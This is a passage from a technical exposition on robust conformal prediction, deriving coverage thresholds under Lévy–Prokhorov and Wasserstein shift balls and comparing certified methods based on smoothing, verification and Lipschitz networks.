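This guarantee implies coverage under distribution shift. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true label is in the prediction set for every input within ε of X. Let Q be a test distribution with W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε, where the distance between points with different labels is infinite. By the definition of W_∞, we can write a test example from Q as (X̃, Y), where (X, Y) has distribution P and X̃ is within ε of X with probability 1. The set for X̃ contains Y whenever the sets for all inputs within ε of X do, so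 coverage under Q is at least 1 − α.

The converse also holds for prediction sets formed by thresholding a continuous score. An attacker who always moves the input to where the true label's score is highest produces a distribution in this W_∞ ball. If coverage holds for that distribution, it holds for all perturbations at once.

This W_∞ ball contains only shifts of the inputs. In a regression problem where the thermometer that supplies the labels also drifts, the user has to account for the label shift separately. The guarantee also doesn't cover replaced points, because it corresponds to ρ = 0. An adversarial method can supply only the local part of a Lévy–Prokhorov guarantee, and ρ needs its own correction.

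### Smoothing the score

Randomized smoothing makes any bounded score Lipschitz by averaging it over noisy copies of the input. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, brought this technique to conformal prediction. They start from a base score S between 0 and 1, average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and apply the inverse of the standard normal CDF Φ:

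s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(E[S(x + noise, y)]).

The smoothed score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ in Euclidean distance, even if S is discontinuous. A perturbation of length ε raises the smoothed score by at most ε/σ, so raising the threshold by ε/σ restores the guarantee.

The constant comes from the overlap of two Gaussian distributions, one of noisy copies of the original input and the other of noisy copies of the input after it moves by ε. If the average score was g before the move, the base score whose average rises most equals 1 on one side of a plane perpendicular to the move and 0 on the other. Its new average is Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional standard Gaussian. *COLEP* (2024), a paper that combines conformal prediction with logical reasoning, states this upper bound and the matching lower bound. After Φ⁻¹ is applied, the average score can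 rise by at most ε/σ. With σ = 2ε, for example, an average score of 0.9 can rise to at most about 0.963.

Adding more noise shrinks the correction but makes the images harder for the classifier to recognize. Choosing Gaussian noise also fixes the norm as Euclidean. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), if we know only how the classifier's outputs are distributed under the noise, the perturbations we can rule out form exactly a Euclidean ball. Other kinds of data need different noise, and for binary data *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also allows a scheme that flips bits at random.

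No one can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so users estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that the original guarantee ignores the resulting error. Bounding the error for each calibration score does not solve this, because the threshold depends on all the scores together. If each of 10,000 bounds holds independently with probability 0.999, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.000045.

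Their repair treats the sample mean itself as the score. This score is random, but it is random in the same way for calibration and test examples, so ordinary conformal prediction remains valid for unperturbed inputs. Only the test example then needs error bounds, one before the perturbation and one after. Each bound fails with probability at most β and has a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) for N noisy copies. Calibrating at level 1 − α + 2β compensates for the possible failures.

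Their experiments use β = 0.001 and N = 256, which give a margin of 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. With this margin and ε/σ = 0.5, any calibration threshold above about 0.64 admits every label. This happened when they applied the repaired method to the original scores on three standard image datasets. The sets contained all 10 labels of CIFAR-10, all 100 of CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 of ImageNet.

Yan and colleagues shrink the sets by using 500 more labelled examples to transform the base score so that fewer scores lie near the threshold. Raising the threshold then adds fewer labels to the sets. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 0.125, the average set size fell to 2.29 with 256 noisy copies and to 1.82 with 4,096. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.25, combining the transformation with a tighter error bound gave an average of 59.1 labels per set.

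### Verifying the network

Neural-network verification bounds a network's output over all inputs within ε of a given point. A fast verifier propagates bounds on the input through the network layer by layer, and the resulting bounds on the output are valid but may be loose. Exact verifiers are too slow for large networks.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) uses such bounds in two ways, one of which is robust calibration. The user replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on s^ε, the highest score within ε of the input, and computes the threshold from these bounds. The ordinary score is enough at test time, because the perturbed test score is no higher than the worst score near the original input, and that worst score is exchangeable with the worst scores of the calibration points. With an exact verifier, this gives the exact correction for the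 W_∞ ball without needing a Lipschitz constant.

With robust inference, the user keeps the ordinary threshold and includes a label if some input within ε of the observed one might give it a low enough score. The original input is within ε of the observed one, so the true label is included whenever it would have been before the attack. The user can choose a different ε for each test input, but has to run the verifier on each one.

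Jeary and colleagues tested both variants on images altered by a standard attack, with a coverage target of 90%. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 0.03, ordinary conformal sets averaged 1.72 labels and covered 87.8%. Robust inference gave 4.45 labels and 98.6% coverage, and robust calibration gave 5.02 labels and 99.5%. The certificate therefore more than doubled the size of the sets, although the attack left ordinary coverage only 2.2 points below the target. The worst possible perturbation would lower coverage by at least as much as this attack did, and by no more than the certificate allows for when it guarantees the target.

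Their test with the maximum norm suggests that much of the gap comes from loose bounds. With a radius of 0.001 per coordinate, the attack on CIFAR-10 lowered coverage slightly more, to 87.2%, but robust inference needed only 2.26 labels on average, half as many as before.

The method also works for regression. In a simulated game between cooperating and hostile agents, the task was to predict the total reward from the starting positions. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.04, coverage of the ordinary intervals fell to 74.5%. Robust calibration raised coverage to 96.6% by lengthening the average interval from 0.49 to 0.81.

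The approach is limited to small and medium-sized networks because the bounds are slow to compute and loose. Computing them took about half a second per image for the CIFAR-10 network and about seven seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network.

### Building the bound into the network

Another option is to train a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Massena and colleagues use layers with orthogonal weights, which don't stretch Euclidean distances, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. If the network has constant L_n and the score, as a function of the network's output, has constant L_s, a perturbation of length ε changes the score by at most L_n·L_s·ε. This is the bound from the propagation result with k = L_n·L_s, and it takes almost no computation. Because the correction is the same for every point, robust calibration and robust inference give identical sets.

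Moving the logit by its largest possible change and then applying the sigmoid gives a tighter bound, because it takes the local slope into account. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.03, this method produced prediction sets with an average of 1.72 labels. A score based on the usual softmax probabilities gave 2.38, because its bound must allow for the label's logit rising while all the others fall. Without an attack, on a standard network, the softmax score was slightly better, with 1.09 labels against 1.14.

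This approach restricts the choice of networks. An existing model needs retraining, and the certificates hold only in the Euclidean norm. The restriction may also reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment with poisoned calibration data, the CIFAR-10 network classified only 72.6% of validation images correctly.

A user who doesn't want larger sets can keep the ordinary threshold and bound the coverage that remains under attack. Massena and colleagues use a second labelled data set to count how often the highest score within ε stays below the threshold. Their bounds hold for all values of ε at once, with high probability. The proof in the appendix adds a correction of 1/m for m evaluation points, which the theorem in the main text omits. Gendler and colleagues earlier offered a similar bound that doesn't need a second data set, but it can fail because it compares a fixed probability with a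 quantity that varies with the calibration data.

### Comparing the certified sets

The table lists average set sizes for a coverage target of 90%. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 labels.

| Method | Data set | Radius | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Yan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.125, ℓ2 | 2.29 of 10 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.125, ℓ2 | 18.3 of 100 |
| | ImageNet | 0.25, ℓ2 | 59.1 of 1,000 |
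| Verification (Jeary and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03, ℓ2 | 4.45 of 10 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.001, ℓ∞ | 2.26 of 10 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.02, ℓ2 | 22.5 of 100 |
| | TinyImageNet | 0.02, ℓ2 | 72.5 of 200 |
| Lipschitz network (Massena and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03, ℓ2 | 1.72 of 10 |
| | ImageNet | 0.02, ℓ2 | 111.0 of 1,000 |

The networks differ as much as the methods do. Jeary and colleagues applied the repaired and transformed smoothing method to their own CIFAR-10 network, which they had not trained on noisy images, and got prediction sets averaging 8.36 labels at a radius of 0.03. Yan and colleagues applied it to a network from earlier work on smoothing and got an average of 2.29 labels at a radius four times as large.

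Massena and colleagues report that their Lipschitz network beats smoothing on ImageNet, where the smoothing method they tested returned all 1,000 labels at a radius ε of 0.02. But they set the standard deviation of the noise, σ, to twice the radius, or only 0.04, so the ratio ε/σ was 0.5. Yan and colleagues used σ = 0.5, which would make the ratio only 0.04 at the same radius. Their sets of 59.1 labels are certified for a radius of 0.25, so they are also valid for 0.02. If both papers scale pixel values the same way, smoothing has produced smaller sets on ImageNet than the Lipschitz network, at a much larger radius. The Lipschitz network is far faster, taking 0.012 seconds per image against about 8 for the smoothing method that Massena and colleagues tested.

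All these radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by one step (1/255) moves a CIFAR image by a Euclidean distance of 0.22 and an ImageNet image by 1.52. These distances are larger than any Euclidean radius in the table for those data sets, so a new camera that makes every picture slightly brighter would cause a shift that exceeds them.

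## What threshold does a Lévy–Prokhorov ball require?

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball requires two changes to the ordinary conformal threshold. The user takes a calibration score of higher rank to allow for the fraction ρ of points that may move anywhere, then adds ε to that score to allow for the small move that every point may make. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that this gives the worst-case quantile exactly.

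From here on, P and Q are the distributions of the calibration and test scores, and ε is in score units. If the score function is k-Lipschitz, ε is k times the distance the data may move. In the temperature example, k = 1, so if the thermometer may drift by up to 0.3 degrees and the sensor may fail on up to 2% of days, the radii are ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02.

### The lowest coverage in the ball

Let F_P and F_Q be the CDFs of P and Q. At a fixed threshold q, coverage is F_Q(q).

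If Q is in the ball, some coupling produces pairs of scores (S, S′), with S from P and S′ from Q, that differ by more than ε with probability at most ρ. Whenever S is at or below q − ε, either S′ is at or below q or the two scores differ by more than ε. Therefore

F_P(q − ε) ≤ F_Q(q) + Prob(|S − S′| > ε) ≤ F_Q(q) + ρ,

and so

F_Q(q) ≥ F_P(q − ε) − ρ for every Q in the ball.

To construct a distribution that attains this bound, we first raise every score by ε. The scores that were above q − ε are now above q, so coverage drops to F_P(q − ε). We then move a fraction ρ of the total mass from scores still at or below q to scores above q, which lowers coverage to F_P(q − ε) − ρ. No more than a fraction ρ of the mass has moved farther than ε. If less than ρ was left to move, coverage is zero, so the worst-case coverage is the larger of F_P(q − ε) − ρ and zero.

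Suppose again that the temperature errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 degree, and that the forecaster keeps the ordinary threshold of 0.900. Drift can reduce coverage to F_P(0.6), which is 60%, and failures can reduce it by another two points, so the forecaster can be sure of only 58% coverage.

The mass lifted in the second step doesn't have to go far. Aolaritei and colleagues move it from just below the threshold to just above it. In the example, the errors between 0.88 and 0.90 after the drift would rise to slightly more than 0.90, a change too small to count as a sensor failure. A drift of 0.32 degrees alone gives the same coverage, since F_P(0.58) is also 58%. That drift is in the ball too, because it produces the same distribution of errors as drifting by 0.3 degrees and then moving the smallest 2% of errors to the top of the range.

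### The largest quantile

The bound on coverage also gives a bound on quantiles. Write Quant(τ; P) for the quantile of P at level τ, and let t = Quant(τ + ρ; P). By the definition of a quantile, F_P(t) is at least τ + ρ. Setting q = t + ε in the coverage bound gives

F_Q(t + ε) ≥ F_P(t) − ρ ≥ τ,

so the τ quantile of Q is at most t + ε.

Some Q in the ball has exactly this quantile. We raise every score by ε, then move the lowest fraction ρ of the mass to t + ε or higher. Consider any value v below t + ε. Since t is the smallest value at which F_P reaches τ + ρ, F_P(v − ε) is less than τ + ρ. Moving the lowest ρ out of the way leaves less than τ of the mass at or below v, so the τ quantile of Q can't be below t + ε. The worst-case quantile is therefore

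largest Quant(τ; Q) over the ball = Quant(τ + ρ; P) + ε.

Aolaritei and colleagues move mass up from just below the quantile, so they need a sequence of distributions to approach this value. If the mass is taken from the bottom of the distribution instead, a single distribution attains it.

A coverage target of 1 − α corresponds to τ = 1 − α, so the threshold is Quant(1 − α + ρ; P) + ε. In the example, the threshold is the 0.92 quantile plus 0.3, or 1.22 degrees.

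The toy ambiguity set in the first section could not handle a drift of 0.05 degrees combined with failures on 3% of days. For this combination, the formula gives a threshold of 0.93 + 0.05 = 0.98.

### Why one radius changes the level and the other the threshold

A graph of the CDF has the score on the horizontal axis and the probability on the vertical axis. Raising every score by ε shifts the curve right by ε, and moving a fraction ρ of the mass from below the threshold to above it lowers the curve there by ρ. We find a quantile by choosing a probability level and reading off the corresponding score, so we correct for both changes by raising the level by ρ and adding ε to the score we read off. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, describes the correction in the same way, as a shift in the quantile level plus a uniform displacement for the largest change in score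 that a local perturbation can cause.

Every model's threshold therefore rises by exactly ε, but the increase due to ρ depends on how far apart the largest scores are. The table gives the 1 − α + ρ quantile for α = 0.1 under two score distributions, before adding ε. In the first, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The second is an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which large scores become steadily rarer but have no upper limit.

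| ρ | Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 2.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.920 | 2.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 3.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.990 | 4.61 |
| 0.099 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

Under the exponential distribution, allowing for 2% of replaced points widens the interval by 10%, and allowing for 9% doubles its width. If the threshold is fixed instead, the coverage lost to ε depends on the distribution, while the coverage lost to replaced points does not.

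### From the distribution to the calibration scores

So far the threshold has depended on P, which the user doesn't know. Aolaritei and colleagues replace P with the n calibration scores, each with weight 1/n. The quantile at level 1 − α + ρ is then the score at rank

r = ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉,

and the threshold is that score plus ε. Their theorem says that if the test score is independent of the calibration scores, and if Q lies in the ball around P, then coverage is at least

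⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n + 1) − ρ.

For the proof, we hold the calibration data fixed and write S_(r) for the score at rank r. The threshold S_(r) + ε is then a fixed number, and the bound on worst-case coverage applies to it:

F_Q(S_(r) + ε) ≥ F_P(S_(r) + ε − ε) − ρ = F_P(S_(r)) − ρ.

The ε in the threshold cancels the drift, leaving F_P(S_(r)), the probability that a new score from the unshifted distribution P is at or below the r-th smallest of the n calibration scores. By the rank argument, this probability averages at least r/(n + 1) over calibration sets. Subtracting ρ from this bound gives the theorem.

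The ball in this proof is centred on the true P, not on the sample, so a small calibration set doesn't require a larger ε or ρ. Sampling error enters only through the difference between r/n and r/(n + 1).

The proof needs the calibration scores to be independent draws from P. Aolaritei and colleagues assume only that they are exchangeable, which is too weak when the test score is independent of them. If a software fault records one random score n times, the copies are exchangeable, but a new independent score from the same continuous distribution is at or below them only half the time.

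The test distribution may, however, depend on the calibration data. The inequality above holds separately for each calibration set, so the bound on average coverage stays the same even if an opponent looks at the calibration scores and then chooses the worst Q in the ball for them.

The guaranteed minimum coverage doesn't depend on ε, but actual coverage does. A larger ε raises the threshold, which increases coverage whenever the drift is smaller than the user allowed for. Aolaritei and colleagues' remark that ε affects the size of the prediction set but not its coverage is therefore true only of the guaranteed minimum.

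### Restoring the target

The guaranteed minimum can fall slightly short of 1 − α. With n = 100, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the rank is 92 and the guarantee is 92/101 − 0.02, about 89.1%. Aolaritei and colleagues correct for this by replacing α in the set's definition with α + (α − ρ − 2)/n. The rank then becomes

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ) + 1⌉.

For the temperature forecasts, with n = 999, the rank is ⌈920 + 1⌉ = 921. The published threshold is the 921st score plus 0.3, or 1.221 degrees.

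The 920th score is enough, by a short derivation that is not in the paper but uses the same proof. The proof works for any rank r from 1 to n, and it guarantees coverage of at least r/(n + 1) − ρ. This is at least 1 − α exactly when r is at least (n + 1)(1 − α + ρ), so the smallest rank that the proof allows is

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉.

In the example the rank is 920, and the guarantee is 920/1,000 − 0.02 = 90%. The published formula adds 1 before rounding, which would make sense if the rank were rounded down, but it is rounded up, so the 1 is unnecessary. Setting both radii to zero confirms this. The formula without the 1 then gives the 900th score, as ordinary conformal prediction does, but the published one gives the 901st.

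No rank below 920 works in the example. Suppose the user takes the 919th score, the smallest 2% of errors jump to 40 degrees, and every other error grows by 0.3. Average coverage is then 919/1,000 − 0.02, or 89.9%.

One rank makes a difference of only 0.001 degrees here, but it can matter with few calibration points. With n = 49, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.08, the shorter formula gives rank 49, the largest calibration score. The published formula gives rank 50, which exceeds the 49 available scores, so the threshold is infinite.

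The next table compares the ordinary threshold of 0.900 with the robust threshold of 0.920 + 0.3 = 1.220 for errors spread evenly between 0 and 1 before any shift.

| What happens after calibration | Coverage at 0.900 | Coverage at 1.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 100% |
| Every error grows by 0.3 | 60% | 92% |
| The same, and 2% of days fail at random | 58.8% | 90.2% |
| The same, but only days the set would have covered fail | 58% | 90% |
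| Every error grows by 0.4 | 50% | 82% |

The robust interval is about 36% wider, and nearly all of the extra width comes from ε. If nothing shifts, the forecaster is left with intervals that are wider than any error. In the last row, the drift is larger than the ball allows and coverage falls below the target, but it is still far higher than at the ordinary threshold.

For a total variation ball (ε = 0), the user raises the rank and adds nothing to the score. Aolaritei and colleagues note that Cauchois and colleagues had already obtained a similar guarantee, since total variation is an f-divergence. For a W_∞ ball (ρ = 0), the user keeps the ordinary rank and adds ε to the score.

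### Combining ρ with a tighter local bound

Adding ε to every score can raise the threshold more than necessary, because the Lipschitz bound is often loose. The verification methods described earlier can give a tighter bound on s^ε(z), the highest score within ε of the data point z, where ε is again a distance between data points.

The coupling argument extends to these bounds, though Aolaritei and colleagues don't take this step. Suppose a coupling of the data distributions moves all but a fraction ρ of the points by at most ε. If a point moves from z to z′ within that distance, its new score is at most s^ε(z). Coverage at a threshold q is therefore at least P(s^ε(Z) ≤ q) − ρ, where Z follows the calibration distribution. The user can compute s^ε, or an upper bound on it, for each calibration point and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉-th smallest value as the threshold, without adding anything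 to it.

A method designed for attackers who alter every input slightly can therefore also guard against a few replaced points, and the only change needed is a higher rank. If differently labelled points again count as more than ε apart, the verifier only has to handle changes in the input.

### How large ρ can be

The rank can't exceed n. Since (n + 1)(1 − α + ρ) has to be at most n, a finite threshold requires

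ρ ≤ α − 1/(n + 1).

With α = 0.1, the limit on ρ is 0.099 for 999 calibration scores, about 0.090 for 100, and 0.05 for 19. Equivalently, n + 1 must be at least 1/(α − ρ). For the same α, ρ = 0.02 requires at least 12 calibration scores, and ρ = 0.09 requires at least 99. At the minimum sample size, the threshold is the largest calibration score plus ε, so a single unusual example can determine the width of every interval.

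If more than a fraction α of the test points can be replaced by points with arbitrarily high scores, no finite threshold guarantees 1 − α coverage. The worst-case quantile is then infinite, even if no score under P exceeds 1. More data therefore can't raise the limit on this fraction above α.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, contradicts itself on this point. In a remark, Aolaritei and colleagues state that the worst-case quantile at level 1 − α equals Quant(1; P), the top of the range of scores under P, whenever ρ ≥ α. But to explain this, they construct distributions in the ball whose quantiles go to infinity. They start from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and move the top fraction ρ of the mass to a score of n, for larger and larger n.

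The example is correct when ρ > α. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, a fifth of the test scores can be 40 or 4,000, so a threshold of Quant(1; P) = 1 guarantees at most 80% coverage. The general formula needs no special rule for this case, because a CDF never reaches 1.1 and the quantile at that level is infinite by the usual convention.

The example fails when ρ equals α. With both at 0.1, exactly 90% of the mass stays between 0 and 0.9, so the 0.9 quantile is 0.9 however far away the rest lies. The worst-case quantile is then Quant(1; P) + ε, which is finite if the scores under P have an upper limit. This doesn't help with a finite calibration set, because the largest of n scores usually lies below that limit. The paper's main results are unaffected, since Aolaritei and colleagues consider only ρ below α after the remark.

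If the score has a maximum, the worst-case quantile can't exceed it, but a threshold at that maximum still includes every label. A large ε can also raise the threshold enough to include every label, even when ρ is small. For example, if the score is one minus the probability of the label and its 0.92 quantile is 0.8, adding ε = 0.3 gives a threshold of 1.1, which is above the maximum score of 1, so every prediction set contains all the labels.

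### Coverage outside the ball

The proof of coverage doesn't use everything that membership in the ball implies. It uses only one inequality between the CDFs,

F_Q(t + ε) ≥ F_P(t) − ρ,

and only at t = S_(r), the calibration score at the chosen rank. A test distribution can satisfy this and still lie far outside the ball.

First, the inequality is one-sided. It holds if at most a fraction ρ of the scores rise by more than ε, however many fall and however far. Suppose settled weather halves every forecast error. One fifth of the original errors were above 0.8, and no error is now above 0.5. That fifth has to move by more than 0.3, so LP_ε is at least 0.2, ten times the permitted ρ, but coverage at the threshold of 1.220 is 100%.

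Scores can also rise a long way without reducing coverage, as long as they stay below the threshold. If every error under 0.5 degrees grew to 0.9, the forecasts would be much worse on average and LP_ε would again be at least 0.2, but those errors would still be below the threshold of 1.220. In the temperature example, the score at rank 920 is usually between about 0.90 and 0.94, so coverage depends only on the fraction of test errors above roughly 1.20 to 1.24 degrees.

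A shift can also be large in the data but small in the scores. In the earlier clinic example, where the share of children rises from 30% to 50%, a ball of data distributions needs ρ of at least 0.2, which is too much for a 90% target. Suppose the model's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for adults and from 0 to 1.1 for children. The total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is only about 0.018. A ball of score distributions with ε = 0 and ρ = 0.02 contains the shift, and a slightly higher rank is enough to keep 90% coverage. The user can't know this from the calibration data alone, because it depends on the distribution of the children's errors staying the same.

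Good coverage on shifted data therefore does not confirm the choice of radii. If a method calibrated for ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02 covers 93% of a new test set, the shift may lie inside the ball, or it may be much larger but happen to move few scores above the threshold.

### What the 90% is an average of

As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee is marginal, so it makes no promise for a particular calibration set, input or group.

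The lowest coverage in the ball varies modestly between calibration sets. For r = 920 and n = 999, F_P(S_(r)) has a Beta distribution with parameters 920 and 80, so its mean is 0.92 and its standard deviation is about 0.009. Subtracting ρ gives a lowest coverage between about 88% and 92% for most calibration sets. A user who wants at least 90% coverage throughout the ball for 95% of calibration sets can take a higher rank, about 934 here, which raises the threshold from 1.220 to 1.234 degrees.

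Variation between groups can be far greater. Suppose the forecasts serve many weather stations, one of which supplies a tenth of the data. The guarantee still holds if the intervals miss every day at that station and never miss elsewhere. A shift within the ball can also be concentrated at one station, because the failures may depend on the input. If the 2% of failures all occur at this station, they affect a fifth of its days.

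Calibrating each station separately would give each its own marginal guarantee, but the radii would then have to hold for each station. The station with all the failures would need ρ = 0.2, which is above the error rate of 0.1, so no finite threshold could guarantee 90% coverage there, however much calibration data it had.

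## What changes when the ball limits average movement instead?

A Wasserstein ball of order p and radius r contains every distribution we can reach by moving probability mass so that the p-th power of the distance moved averages at most r^p. If we know the score distribution, we can easily compute the threshold that guarantees coverage over the ball. Guaranteeing coverage from a calibration sample is harder, because the threshold depends on how the largest scores are spread.

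As before, P and Q are distributions of scores, and multiplying a W_p radius on the data by the Lipschitz constant k gives a radius on the scores. In *When Environments Shift*, for example, the score divides a prediction error by a scale, so k is one over the smallest scale. Let β be the coverage target 1 − α, F the CDF of P, and F⁻¹(u) the quantile of P at level u.

### The cheapest attack

Coverage depends only on whether each score exceeds the threshold q, so the way to lower it with the least average movement is to raise the scores just below q to just above it and leave the others unchanged.

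To bring coverage below β, more than a fraction 1 − β of the mass must end up above q. The cheapest mass to use is the top 1 − β of the scores, at levels u between β and 1. Lifting them all to q costs

C(q) = ∫_β^1 (q − F⁻¹(u))₊^p du,

where x₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The worst-case β-quantile is the value of q at which this cost uses up the budget:

C(q) = r^p.

To prove this, let Q be a test distribution in the ball, with CDF G and β-quantile v. On a line, matching the scores in order is an optimal transport plan, so W_p(P, Q)^p is the integral of |G⁻¹(u) − F⁻¹(u)|^p over all levels u. Above level β, G⁻¹(u) is at least v, so the integral is at least C(v). Since Q is in the ball, C(v) is at most r^p, so v can't exceed q. Conversely, for any v between the ordinary quantile and q, lifting the top 1 − β of the scores to v gives a distribution strictly inside the ball. We can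 then lift a little more mass to v without leaving the ball, which makes v the β-quantile.

C(q) starts at zero and eventually grows without limit as q increases, so the threshold q is finite for every finite r. The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold, by contrast, is infinite once ρ exceeds α.

### Uniform scores

In the temperature example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F⁻¹(u) = u. As long as q is at most 1, the cost is (q − β)^(p+1)/(p + 1), which gives

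q = β + ((p + 1) r^p)^(1/(p+1)).

For β = 0.9 and a radius of only 0.001 degrees, the thresholds are as follows.

| Order p | Threshold q | Increase over 0.900, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 5.5 |
| ∞ | 0.901 | 1 |

With p = 1, an average movement of a thousandth of a degree widens the interval by 0.045 degrees on each side. In the worst case, all the movement goes to the 4.5% of scores between 0.900 and 0.945, which rise by 0.022 on average. The widening is proportional to the square root of the radius r, so dividing r by four only halves it. Higher orders penalize long moves more heavily relative to short ones, so the same concentrated shift needs a larger radius.

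The increase also depends on how many scores lie just above the ordinary quantile. When there are fewer, the same radius allows them to be moved farther, so the threshold rises more. If the density there is f, the increase is roughly ((p + 1) r^p/f)^(1/(p+1)) for small r. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the density at the 0.9 quantile is 0.1 instead of 1. With p = 1 and the same radius of 0.001, the threshold rises by 0.145, from 2.303 to 2.447.

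### Agreement with finance and chance constraints

In finance, a quantile of a loss is called its value-at-risk. In *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) give the same formula for its worst case over a Wasserstein ball, for every finite p of at least 1, and credit it to a 2022 paper. In their worst case, too, the losses up to level β stay in place, and those above it that were less than q rise to q.

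They also use a result for losses that are linear in the data. The possible distributions of such a loss form exactly a one-dimensional Wasserstein ball, whose radius is the original radius multiplied by a norm of the coefficients. For a linear forecast with the signed error as its score, every distribution in the score ball could therefore come from a data distribution in the original ball.

The formula also agrees with work on chance constraints, which require a system to be safe with high probability. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) considers all distributions within a W_1 ball around N data points and reproduces an earlier theorem on the greatest probability of an unsafe outcome. In the worst case, the points nearest the unsafe region move into it first, until the average movement reaches the ball's radius. If necessary,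 only part of the last point's probability moves.

We can apply this to the list of 999 scores from 0.001 to 0.999, again with r = 0.001. Let scores of 0.945 or more be unsafe, which includes 55 scores before any movement. The scores can move by 0.999 degrees in total, and raising the next 44 to 0.945 uses 0.001 + 0.002 + … + 0.044 = 0.990. The remaining 0.009 is enough to move a fifth of the next score's weight, which is 0.045 away. That makes 99.2 unsafe scores out of 999, or 9.93%. If the unsafe region starts at 0.944 instead, the result is 10.03%. The threshold for 90% coverage therefore lies between 0.944 and 0.945, which agrees with the formula's 0.9447.

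### A bound from the mean of the worst scores

A simpler upper bound is available for p = 1. Since (q − x)₊ is at least q − x, the budget r is at least (1 − β)q minus the integral of F⁻¹ from β to 1. Rearranging gives

q ≤ (mean of the worst 1 − β of scores) + r/(1 − β).

For the uniform scores, the worst tenth has a mean of 0.95, so the bound is 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96, while the exact value is 0.945. Even at r = 0 the bound is 0.95, well above the ordinary threshold of 0.900. The bound becomes exact at r = 0.005, where q reaches 1 and no scores lie above it.

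For general p, the last term is r/(1 − β)^(1/p). With p = 2, the bound is 0.953, while the exact value is 0.914. Liu and colleagues prove that for p > 1 the bound is exact only if all scores above level β are equal.

The mean of the worst losses is called expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that, for a linear loss, its worst case is its value under P plus a term proportional to the radius. The bound on q is therefore the exact threshold for a stricter condition, one that limits the average size of the worst errors. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a chance constraint with this stricter condition can lead to much worse decisions. The bound can be infinite even when q is finite. For example, if a score exceeds v with probability 1/v for every v above 1, the mean of the worst tenth is infinite. With p = 1 and r = 0.001, however,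 the exact threshold rises only from 10 to about 10.45.

### The price of one radius for two kinds of fault

The next table compares the thresholds for two faults from the temperature example, a drift of 0.05 degrees and random sensor failures that cause errors of 40 degrees on 3% of days. Each ball is just large enough to contain the fault.

| Ball | Drift of 0.05 degrees | Failures on 3% of days |
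|---|---|---|
| Lévy–Prokhorov | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| W_1 | 1.45 | 12.8 |
| W_2 | 1.11 | 22.3 |
| W_∞ | 0.95 | 39.9 |

The drift moves every score by 0.05 degrees, so a W_1 ball must have a radius of at least 0.05 to include it. But that ball also includes distributions that raise the largest tenth of scores by 0.5 degrees each and leave the rest unchanged. Including the sensor failures requires a W_1 radius of about 1.2 degrees, and this radius grows with the size of the errors. If a failed sensor caused errors of 4,000 degrees, the W_1 threshold would be about 1,200 degrees, while the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold would still be 0.93.

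A Wasserstein radius is more useful when the user knows the average movement but not how it is distributed.

*Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* (Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard, 2026) replaces the squared distance with measures of movement that can weight a rise differently from an equal fall. The worst case still lifts the top scores to a common level. No score falls, so the weight on downward moves doesn't affect the threshold. Because the worst case always has this form, a user who imposes several such limits around the same P needs only the lowest of the individual thresholds.

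This worst case is also rather artificial, with a gap in the scores below q and a cluster at q. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard found in a numerical study that requiring the test distribution to have a single peak significantly tightened the bounds for W_2 balls. This requirement would also shrink prediction sets, but the user would have to justify it for future data.

### Why a robust quantile regression is not enough

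A quantile also minimizes an average loss, called the check loss. For the 0.9 quantile, this loss is 0.9 times the distance between the score and the threshold when the score is above the threshold, and 0.1 times that distance when it is below. Minimizing the worst-case check loss over a Wasserstein ball might therefore give a robust threshold.

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) solve this problem in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*. Applied to scores alone, their formula leaves the 0.9 quantile unchanged for p = 1, raises it by 4r/3 for p = 2, and raises it by 0.8r for p = ∞. In the uniform example with r = 0.001, the thresholds are 0.9000, 0.9013 and 0.9008. All three are too low to guarantee 90% coverage. Even for p = ∞, where the threshold is 0.9008, a drift of 0.001 reduces coverage to 89.98%. The check loss depends on how far scores lie from the threshold on both sides,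 whereas coverage depends only on how many lie above it.

### Known scores and an unknown distribution

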